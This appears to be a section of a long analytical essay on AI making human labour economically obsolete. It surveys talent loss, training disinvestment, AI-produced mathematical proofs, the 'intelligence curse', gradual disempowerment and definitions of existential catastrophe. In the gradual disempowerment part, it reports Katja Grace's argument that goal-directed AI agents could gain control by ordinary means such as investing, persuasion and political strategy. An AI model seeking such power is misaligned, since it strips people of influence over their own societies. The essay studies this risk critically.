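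The 10% figure probably still understates wasted talent, because it leaves out everyone no teacher ever entered for a competition. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals.

Society already wastes a lot of talent, and mass obsolescence could make it waste more. But a society that gave every child good teachers and contact with researchers might end up with more inventors than ours, even if it had no jobs for them.

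### Scientists who did not need a salary

Some of the most important scientists never had to earn a living. Robert Boyle lived on rents from Irish estates, and his experiments with an air pump led to the law relating the pressure of a gas to its volume. Henry Cavendish, who inherited a fortune, identified hydrogen as a distinct gas in 1766 and measured the density of the Earth in 1798 to within about 1%. Charles Darwin lived on family money and spent eight years studying barnacles before he published *On the Origin of Species*.

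These men show that people can make discoveries even when they don't need the money. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because we remember them and forget the many gentlemen with similar incomes who spent their time on leisure such as fox hunting.

They had much more than an income. Boyle could afford to employ Robert Hooke, a brilliant experimenter, who built the air pump for him. Darwin had been to two universities and exchanged letters with some two thousand people, from geologists to pigeon breeders. All three belonged to the Royal Society, where other members read their work and argued with it. In Marienthal, by contrast, the villagers borrowed half as many books from the free library after they lost their jobs.

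An audience gives people a reason to finish things. Cavendish cared little for an audience and left most of his electrical experiments unpublished. By the time James Clerk Maxwell published them in 1879, others had rediscovered the main results. Darwin had delayed publishing his theory for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace, who sold specimens for a living, sent him the same idea in 1858. Darwin's book came out the following year.

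Governments could fairly easily give courses and equipment to people who are economically obsolete. Giving them colleagues who needed their results would be harder, particularly if machines produced those results first.

### Training for work that may disappear

Anticipatory disinvestment is the fall in training when people expect a skill to be automated. Training takes years to pay off, so people may give up on a skill long before a machine can replace it.

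Suppose a course costs $200,000, including lost wages, and raises a person's earnings by $20,000 a year. Ignoring retirement, the course is worth

$$V = \frac{b}{r+h}$$

where $b$ is the yearly gain, $r$ the interest rate and $h$ the chance each year that the skill becomes worthless. At 4% interest and with no risk of automation, the course is worth $500,000. With a 10% risk each year it is worth about $143,000, and the student would do better to stay away. The break-even risk is 6% a year, which means an average wait of about 17 years before automation. A student could reasonably decide against a skill that employers will probably still want in a decade.

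In *Obsolescence Rents* (2023), Costas Cavounidis and colleagues found this pattern among teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. As the switch to motor trucks neared, young men stayed out of the trade and the remaining drivers got older, but their wages rose. Higher pay for the few who still enter a threatened occupation limits the fall in training, at least while there is demand for the work.

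The forecast can also be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, but nine years later American hospitals had a shortage of them.

It is hard to tell how much AI has already contributed to this. In an October 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of respondents said undergraduate enrolment in their computing programmes had fallen that autumn. But technology companies had also been cutting jobs for other reasons, and some students had switched to new degrees in AI.

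Employers may be cutting back on training too. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than comparable firms, mostly because they hired fewer, while senior employment kept growing. English bootmaking had shrunk in much the same way. However, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records and found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. Neither study measured whether young people learned less.

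*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower in an exam where nobody had help. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

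Adults can have the same problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than people who let it write the code. Both experiments covered short periods, and students might well learn more from a good AI tutor than in a crowded classroom. The risk is greatest for people who want the task finished and see no reason to learn how to do it, and many people might feel that way about a skill that no longer pays.

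### When machines make the discoveries

Mass obsolescence could mean fewer inventions, fewer human inventors, or both. If machines can invent, a society might have plenty of inventions but hardly any human inventors. In 2026 it began to look as if this might happen in mathematics.

On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents found it in less than four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. In October the company published 377 more results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all came from a simple prompt.

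On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he had worked on the proof for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His expertise was important in steering the work, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

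Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Several independent programs had accepted it, and two others had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president said the rules predate AI and the institute had not decided who would get the money, according to *Math*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

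Mathematicians have had more trouble with some of the other results. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The second half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open.

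The Yang–Mills proof builds on work from the 1980s by one man, Tadeusz Balaban. The physicist Edward Witten told the same outlet that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of such people delayed the proof by some thirty years, and a machine then made up for the shortage. If machines normally did this, lost Einsteins would matter much less to the supply of discoveries.

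The effect on human mathematicians may be very different. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wept when he found that OpenAI's October papers solved 16 problems he had worked on for years. Nobody yet knows how many students will choose another subject as a result.

Go offers some hope. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) that professionals began to play better and more original moves after superhuman programs appeared. But Lee Sedol, who lost to a program in 2016, retired three years later and said that AI could not be defeated. Go tournaments also ban computers, so people can still win, whereas a mathematician who wants to be first to prove a theorem has no such protection. Some mathematicians may be content to understand a proof that a machine found. Alpöge expects his proof to become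 much simpler, but his attempts to get a readable version from Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages.

People are also still doing original work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Other mathematicians were still checking it in late November.

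Mathematics is also an unusually easy subject in which to replace inventors, because a computer can check the answer. A new drug still has to go through trials on patients, even if a machine designed it. Even in mathematics, experts had to check that the standard Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis meant what mathematicians mean by it, and it took Hansen's team to notice the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. If too few people trained to do this checking, a society could lose reliable inventions as well as inventors, or fail to notice that it had been given the wrong inventions.

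Invention would also depend on whoever owned the machines. Boyle could choose his own experiments, but people who need a company's machine to invent have to let the company decide which problems to work on and what to publish. OpenAI had still not released its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof when the physicists approved it, and gave no reason.

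## AI that could do most people's work

The handloom weavers, the Africans who lost their places on white farms to machines and the villagers of Marienthal all lived in economies that still needed human work. Employed relatives could send money, and employed taxpayers could pay for relief. In the present form of the claim, AI and robots become cheaper than people at nearly everything within a decade or two. Nearly everyone would then become superfluous at about the same time, so few workers would be left to provide that help.

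*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes AI that could do most people's work as one of two possible futures. In the milder one, AI makes many kinds of expertise worthless but creates demand for others that we can't yet imagine, and the hard part is moving people from the old work to the new. In the harsher one, machines make human expertise economically worthless, and the hard part is keeping democracy stable without a labour market that gives most adults an income.

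### How the argument developed

The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the idea in *Homo Deus* (2016), which predicts a "useless class" of people who are unemployable as well as unemployed. He argued that liberal rights spread partly because modern states needed millions of healthy workers and soldiers, and that elites might lose interest in ordinary people once machines did both jobs. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he added that people may find it harder to fight irrelevance than exploitation. This is close to Wright's distinction, since exploited workers can strike only because their labour is needed.

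Andrew Critch and David Krueger brought the idea into AI safety research. Their 2020 agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, lists the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. People whose labour the economy no longer needs would have less bargaining power over how AI is used. Krueger later co-wrote one of the two 2025 texts that set out the argument most fully.

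### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the idea that people matter to a ruler for the money they bring in and the threat they pose, and they apply the same idea to large companies. For example, Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rival firms wanted to hire the same programmers.

The argument then runs as follows:

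1. AI does the work for less, so companies stop hiring people.
2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies and the businesses that use AI.
3. Schools and other public services no longer pay for themselves, so governments cut them and favour whatever helps the AI companies.
4. People without wages have little to spend, so the businesses that serve them close.
5. The owners of AI, land and energy trade mainly with each other and with governments.
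6. Everyone else depends on charity, if there is any.

Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, but say a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund schools.

They also suggest treating it as a warning sign if taxes on AI companies and their customers come to provide as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). Governments would then be getting into the position of an oil state. For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

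The comparison with oil supports the argument less than Drago and Laine suggest. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, while 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and Congo has been through long wars. Better evidence comes from oil states, where rulers who don't need their people often share some of the oil money anyway.

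Drago and Laine acknowledge that a rebellion in Oman led to schools and clinics, but they don't think the case offers much hope. They argue that a ruler can take back concessions once the danger has passed, and that AI may let a state spot rebels early and defeat them with drones. Theory gives some support to the worry about concessions, but Oman's government kept paying for its schools long after it had beaten the rebels.

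They put more weight on competition between states, which might push even a kind government to neglect its people. Suppose two countries each earn 100 from machines. The first spends 40 on its people and invests 10 in more machines, while the second spends 10 on its people and invests 40. If every unit invested raises yearly income by 0.3 and each country keeps dividing its income this way, the first grows by 3% a year and the second by 12%. After ten years their incomes are 134 and 311, and the second country can buy a much bigger army.

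Today this pressure mostly works in people's favour, because a country with healthy, educated citizens is usually richer and stronger. New technology can reverse this, Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which Drago and Laine cite. When weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce, a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Power spread more widely once weapons were made of iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry.

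Competition might not be so decisive, though. Small countries survive next to much richer ones because of alliances, treaties, and the lives and money that conquest would take. The generous country in the example might also limit its military spending to what it needed to deter an attack.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anybody is selfish or cruel. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also exercise implicit control because the systems can't run without them.

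For instance, nobody has to order farmers, sailors and baristas to supply coffee, because they want to earn money. Their customers can pay because they earn money too. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit kind of control matters more than the explicit kind, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

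AI could weaken strikes by doing the strikers' jobs, and boycotts by leaving the boycotters with no money to spend. Today a company that does something disgraceful may have trouble finding staff, but AI workers might do the work anyway.

Each step towards replacing people with AI would look sensible to whoever took it. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers may beat one that waits for a manager's approval. Employers also have to pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes for human workers, but not for software. A country that insists on human officials and officers may fall behind its rivals.

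The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence over what happens, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People have money from shares or benefits, but most production serves AI systems' purposes | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
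| Culture | Human art thrives but has little influence on the wider culture | People can't follow the culture around them, and it manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what the law is and how to change it | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat, under laws they can't understand |

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Under absolute disempowerment, some things might still be cheap, so people could have endless entertainment but be unable to afford a place to live.

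The state can restrain companies, and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence can just as easily spread damage. A company that has automated its work can use the profits to lobby for looser rules and to advertise the benefits of AI. Looser rules bring more automation and more profit, and the state comes to depend on the company's taxes.

Trying to fix one system can also put more strain on another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, they all depend on the state instead of on employers. A worker who falls out with an employer can look for another, but a man in Marienthal who lost his relief had nowhere else to apply. Similarly, giving governments more power to control AI-made propaganda would also give them more power over what people hear.

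Kulveit and colleagues give the tobacco industry as an example of harmful influence, since it spent decades shaping law and public attitudes. Tobacco also shows that such influence can be corrected. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most cigarette advertising, and smoking fell. The companies were rich, but doctors, voters and taxpayers had influence too. The argument depends on these people having much less influence once AI could do most people's work.

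In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argues that unemployment would be only the most visible part of a general loss of human power. AI agents that were better than people at their jobs would probably also be better at investing, persuading and political strategy. If those agents had goals of their own, they could gain control by ordinary means, without attacking anybody.

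Pensioners are a difficult case for Grace's claim that unemployable people can't do well in politics. Few of them could get a job, but politicians court them because they vote. Grace could answthat pensioners compete for influence with other human beings, who are no better at it. That answer depends on AI agents that compete for influence, but cheap machines without any political aims could also make people obsolete.

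### Soldiers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues list military service, work and taxes among the things states have needed from their citizens. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers had to bargain with their populations for the money and men to fight wars, and gave up some power in return.

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, turns this into a formal model. It resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the British reforms, except that the threat is a foreign enemy instead of a revolt. In the model, a mass army is useful only if the conscripts fight hard, and the vote is a more believable reward for them than a promise of land or pensions after the war.

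In the model, rulers share power when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is slight, they don't need soldiers enough to give the soldiers anything. If it is severe and lasting, they will still need soldiers next year, so the soldiers can believe a promise of money and the rulers don't have to offer the vote.

Sweden fits the general idea well. It introduced universal conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". In 1909 parliament extended the vote to nearly all men. Britain gave the vote to all men in 1918, when millions of them were in uniform. But Russia introduced universal military service in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. France conscripted West Africans in the First World War and left most of them without a vote until after the Second World War. Switzerland, which relies on conscripts, didn't let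 women vote in national elections until 1971.

Mass armies may also have helped people without property get money from those who had it. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries which mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised their top tax rates much more than countries which didn't. Many people thought that if the state conscripted young men, it should also take something from the rich.

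Governments have needed fewer soldiers for some time. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage conclude from data on thirteen great powers since 1600 that railways made very large armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. This is good evidence that rights can outlast the need that helped to create them. However, both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

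Soldiers have another kind of leverage that doesn't depend on foreign wars, because they can refuse to shoot at their own people. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd fired on crowds on a Sunday, and the next day many of them mutinied and joined the protest. The tsar abdicated within the week.

Suppose an order works only if $n$ people all carry it out, and each of them has an independent chance $q$ of refusing. The chance that the order succeeds is

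$$(1-q)^n$$

If one person in twenty would refuse, an order that needs ten people succeeds about 60% of the time, and one that needs a hundred succeeds less than 1% of the time. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch each other and fear punishment, and a commander can usually do without a few of them. Even so, it matters a great deal whether ten people or ten thousand must cooperate to carry out a massacre.

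Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised this problem in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his worry as too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's help. He considers it wholly illegitimate for a democracy to use mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people, but accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defence.

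Surveillance would weaken protest at an earlier stage. A government that can read messages and track faces may be able to arrest the organisers before a crowd forms, without needing soldiers to shoot anyone. Drones could shift power towards rebels if they are cheap enough for rebels to buy, as iron once did. Whether this happens depends on who controls the factories, chips and software, and on whether a small group with simple drones can do much harm to a state with better ones.

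### Could democracies tax the machines?

The simplest objection is that a democracy could tax the machines and give everyone an income. Whether it could afford this depends mostly on growth. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers get 60. If automation doubles income to 200 but workers get only 20, the owners receive 180. The government could restore the workers' 60 by taking 40 from the owners, a tax of 22%. If total income stayed at 100 and workers got 10, restoring their 60 would require a tax of 56%. The government would also have to replace the lost taxes on wages, so the real rates would be higher.

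In the first case the owners would still be far richer than before, but they could move their wealth to a country that doesn't tax it. Drago and Laine add that a country that pays a generous income may fall behind its rivals. These are reasons to doubt that a single country could comfortably pay such an income, but they don't show that voters wouldn't demand it. South African voters have kept their country's social grants, though people with jobs still pay for much of them.

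Amodei's essay has a chapter on the economy named after Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. He warns there that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, and that the social contract may fail if the economy can run without them. Company heads rarely say this about their own products. He also favours taxes to share the gains, so he evidently thinks democracies could still act in time.

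### People own things, but mostly not much

People who own shares would get richer as machines replaced workers. *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay by Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman (2026), describes a class that is already well placed for this. Its members, about 3% of the population, are in the top tenth of Americans by income from work, income from capital and total income. They would still have their investments if they lost their jobs, and their salaries if the stock market fell.

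Most people don't have this protection. According to Internazionale's *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian version of the essay, 60% of American households have a negligible income from capital. In 2021, the figures were 79% in Spain, 93% in Colombia and 96% in Peru. The American class with high incomes from both capital and work gets about $20,500 per person from capital each year. A family of four receiving that much per person could live on it, but few others come close.

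Some of the workers most exposed to AI are relatively safe because they own shares. In a Morgan Stanley analysis reported by Fortune (2026), median pay is $97,000 in highly exposed occupations and $46,000 in the least exposed. Higher earners are more likely to own shares, and the top fifth hold 87% of the shares that Americans own directly or through mutual funds. A cleaner with no savings is less likely to lose her job to a chatbot, but would have nothing to live on if a robot eventually took it.

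Owners might not stay in control either. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs who understood the new industries better. Owners who let AI manage their money could lose track of what it was doing and eventually lose the money.

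This possibility is a reason to doubt that a small elite would rule over everyone else, and it gives owners a reason to want limits on AI. But each owner may gain by automating faster than competitors, even if all of them would be safer going slowly. English landowners stayed rich for generations while their power declined, which suggests that property could protect people's living standards for longer than their influence.

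### Rights that don't depend on usefulness

People have rights for many reasons besides their usefulness. Religious and moral beliefs led people to campaign to abolish slavery even though slaves were useful to their owners. Constitutions protect people who will never work, and courts enforce those protections.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that all these protections developed in societies that needed most of their members. A court that protects a disabled man's pension relies on police, clerks and a government used to obeying courts, and these have relied on ordinary people. History can't settle this disagreement, because no society has tried to keep such rights after nearly everyone's work lost its value.

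Milanović and Gilman's account of the rich offers some hope, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. For decades the best-paid Americans could tell everyone else that they were rich because they were useful, and that others could become rich the same way. If AI did the useful work, this defence would fail for owners as well as workers, and voters might see less reason to let the owners keep the money. HuffPost's *Si la IA y la robótica llegaran a reemplazar el trabajo humano* reports an interview in which Milanović says that replacing human labour entirely would end capitalism. Whatever followed could be much fairer or much worse.

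### The labour market in 2026

People in San Francisco's AI companies often talk about a "permanent underclass" of people who will own nothing and have no valuable work to sell. Al Bayan's *هل يسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي في ظهور "طبقة اجتماعية" جديدة؟* (2026) notes that the phrase could also describe people whose jobs are so badly paid and insecure that they can't give their children a better start. That would be a serious injustice, but it would not make them economically obsolete.

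Al Bayan reports that by early August 2026 the United States had seen no general jump in unemployment or layoffs that anyone could clearly attribute to AI. New claims for unemployment benefit were low, and announced layoffs in July were the lowest in two years.

Employers blamed AI for 101,743 job cuts in the first half of the year, about 23% of all the cuts they announced, according to Savage Minds' *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition*. The true number could be higher if some employers gave other reasons for cuts that AI caused, or lower if some blamed AI because it sounds better to investors than admitting poor sales. Either way, the number is small for a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

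The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. In an August 2026 update of their study of American payrolls, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes reasons to doubt that AI is the main cause. Some researchers blame working from home, which makes it harder to train new staff. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the firms using chatbots weren't driving the fall. Entry-level jobs in Australia have mostly held up.

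Inside companies, AI has often made inexperienced workers more useful. When more than 5,000 customer-support agents got an AI assistant, they became 15% more productive on average, and the less skilled and experienced agents solved around 30% more problems an hour. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did about as well as unaided agents with more than six months' experience. This helps beginners who get hired, but employers may also need fewer agents and see less reason to pay extra for experience.

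Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Those companies still employ engineers to decide what to build and to check the result, as one would expect while AI can do most, but not all, of the tasks in a job.

Krugman (2026) says in *The New Inequality* that wages are a declining share of national income in the United States, and that a growing part of the rest goes to a very small group who live on what they own. The Bank of America Institute similarly found that recent productivity gains have mostly gone to profits, according to an article on the economist Joseph Stiglitz (Fortune, 2026).

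Pay can rise while labour's share of national income falls, if profits rise faster, so a falling share doesn't mean that work is losing its value. If national income grows by 20% and the labour share drops from 60% to 57%, total pay still rises by 14%. Krugman also dates the shift in income towards owners to around 2000, long before chatbots.

None of these figures shows that people have become obsolete, but they can't rule out that it will happen. Unemployment figures may miss the early stages, as in Young's satire, and layoff figures don't count jobs that companies don't refill when staff leave. In some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so a good year for pay is weak evidence about the following decade.

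Forecasts by company heads are not much help. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A year later, according to Savage Minds, he was invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that total demand for something may rise when it gets cheaper. His first warning may still prove right, since the five years are not up. But he sells the technology, and both statements make it sound important.

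### Ways to keep some leverage

Jess Whittlestone, a British AI policy researcher, points out in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that many proposals would give people money but no leverage. A basic income helps people without jobs to live, but she asks how they could have power in a society that doesn't need their work.

One proposed response is to give people a share in ownership. In May 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered officials to look into worker ownership and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone assets instead of benefits. In *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes a "universal basic share" of the profits of the world economy. He warns that if one country did this alone, investors could move so much money out that its economy would collapse.

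Shares keep people powerful only if they hold on to them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s. Many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but people would also need votes in the companies, because otherwise managers could keep the profits and pay no dividends.

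A public fund is harder to sell off, but politicians can still change the payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut that year's dividend by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Alaskans could campaign against him, and he left office after one term. Such a cut would hurt people with no other income much more, and they might have less power to reverse it.

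Taxes on AI are simpler to introduce. US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one, along with a requirement that businesses give workers a stake. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the money partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors, so that people keep some influence as well as an income. Such taxes would last only if countries agreed on them and governments still wanted to collect them after AI companies had become their main source of revenue.

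Whittlestone suggests reserving certain jobs for people because of the power they carry, rather than for the usual reason that somebody needs the job. On her view, a seat in parliament or control of a power grid might matter more than a million jobs in shops. Reserving such jobs would affect few workers, so it would cost much less than a general ban on automation. But a judge who signs whatever the AI drafts no longer holds the power that the job was reserved to protect. The people in reserved jobs would have to stay able to do the work themselves, or at least to notice when the AI was wrong. They would also have to resist pressure from superiors who found them slow.

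Drago and Laine would rather build technology that keeps people useful and doesn't concentrate power in a few hands. If a person working with AI does better than AI alone, employers have reason to hire people even if no law requires it. This is the only proposal here that would preserve the old kind of leverage. It works only while people can add something, which may not be long. In the years after Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, a strong player with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone. By most accounts, the programs have since become so good that a human partner hardly helps.

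Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries will try harder to get around a rule the more they lose by following it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

Voters have had little chance to choose among these ideas. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that no one had voted to replace people with machines and no one would if asked. Opinion polls partly support him. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, which Savage Minds cites, 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good and 9% thought the opposite. A party that promised to slow AI down, or to share what it earns, could appeal to many people who can still vote and still have jobs they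 could refuse to do.

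## Whether it would meet the definitions of an existential catastrophe

Mass obsolescence could leave people in very different situations, depending on who controlled the machines and what they did with them. Three outcomes cover most of the range:

- A: most people are poor and closely policed, and have no influence over how their rulers behave.
- B: most people have good homes, food and medicine, but no influence.
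- C: most people have the same comforts, along with votes and civil liberties, but few of them produce anything that others need.

A resembles the resettlement areas of apartheid South Africa, extended to most of the world. B is closer to the life of citizens in the richest Gulf monarchies. No country has ever been like C. In A and B, a small group of people or a set of AI systems makes the important decisions.

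### The main definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as the danger of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four groups:

- Bangs are sudden extinctions.
- In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman", which roughly means having far greater abilities than ours.
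- In a shriek, some do become posthuman, but they realise only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

An oppressive world government counts as a crunch if it permanently stops technological progress, and as a shriek if it allows progress but uses it for very little that is worthwhile.

Bostrom revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. The new categories depend on technological maturity, roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Humanity survives but never reaches maturity in permanent stagnation, while in flawed realisation it reaches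 maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. The other two categories are extinction and subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, summarises his three types of dystopia: undesired ones, which nobody living in them wants; enforced ones, which some people want; and desired ones, which most or all people want.

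Ord deliberately left open how to measure potential, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why this matters for dictatorships. If potential is the value of the best future still open, a dictatorship may destroy none of it, because the dictator could free everybody tomorrow, in the sense that Carlsmith could jump out of a window, though he won't.

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Suppose a free world has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth 5, giving an expected value of 52.5. If a dictator takes over and the chance of the good future falls to 1%, the expected value falls to about 6, although the best possible future is still worth 100.

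Carlsmith points out, but doesn't try to resolve, an odd consequence of counting probabilities in this way. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future would fall, and the discovery itself could count as an existential catastrophe.

Other definitions require mass death or the end of civilisation. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, so they leave out technological unemployment and self-driving car accidents. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years.

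### Testing the three outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent human disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right. People would have to lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of regaining it, but they could still be healthy and prosperous.

The table assumes that each outcome covers the whole world and never ends.

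| Definition | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes: a stable repressive world regime is one of his examples | Yes, if the rulers realise little of what is possible | Probably not: free people can still change course |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes: stagnation if the rulers halt technology, flawed realisation if they don't | Yes, if technology stops or the rulers waste it | Only if machines stop inventing too, or the life people choose is dismal and they can't leave it |
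| Ord, 2020 | Yes: usually an enforced dystopia | Yes, if it has little value: enforced, or desired if people are content | Only as a desired dystopia |
| Carlsmith | Yes: the rulers are unlikely to allow anything much better | Depends on what the rulers would realistically do | Probably not: better futures remain realistic |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Yes, if nearly everyone has lost influence | Yes, on the same condition: comfort makes no difference | No: people keep their influence |
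| Turchin and Denkenberger | Only if humanity dies out or civilisation ends | Same condition, less likely | Same condition, less likely |
| A tenth of humanity dead in five years | Only if hunger or violence kills that many | No | No |

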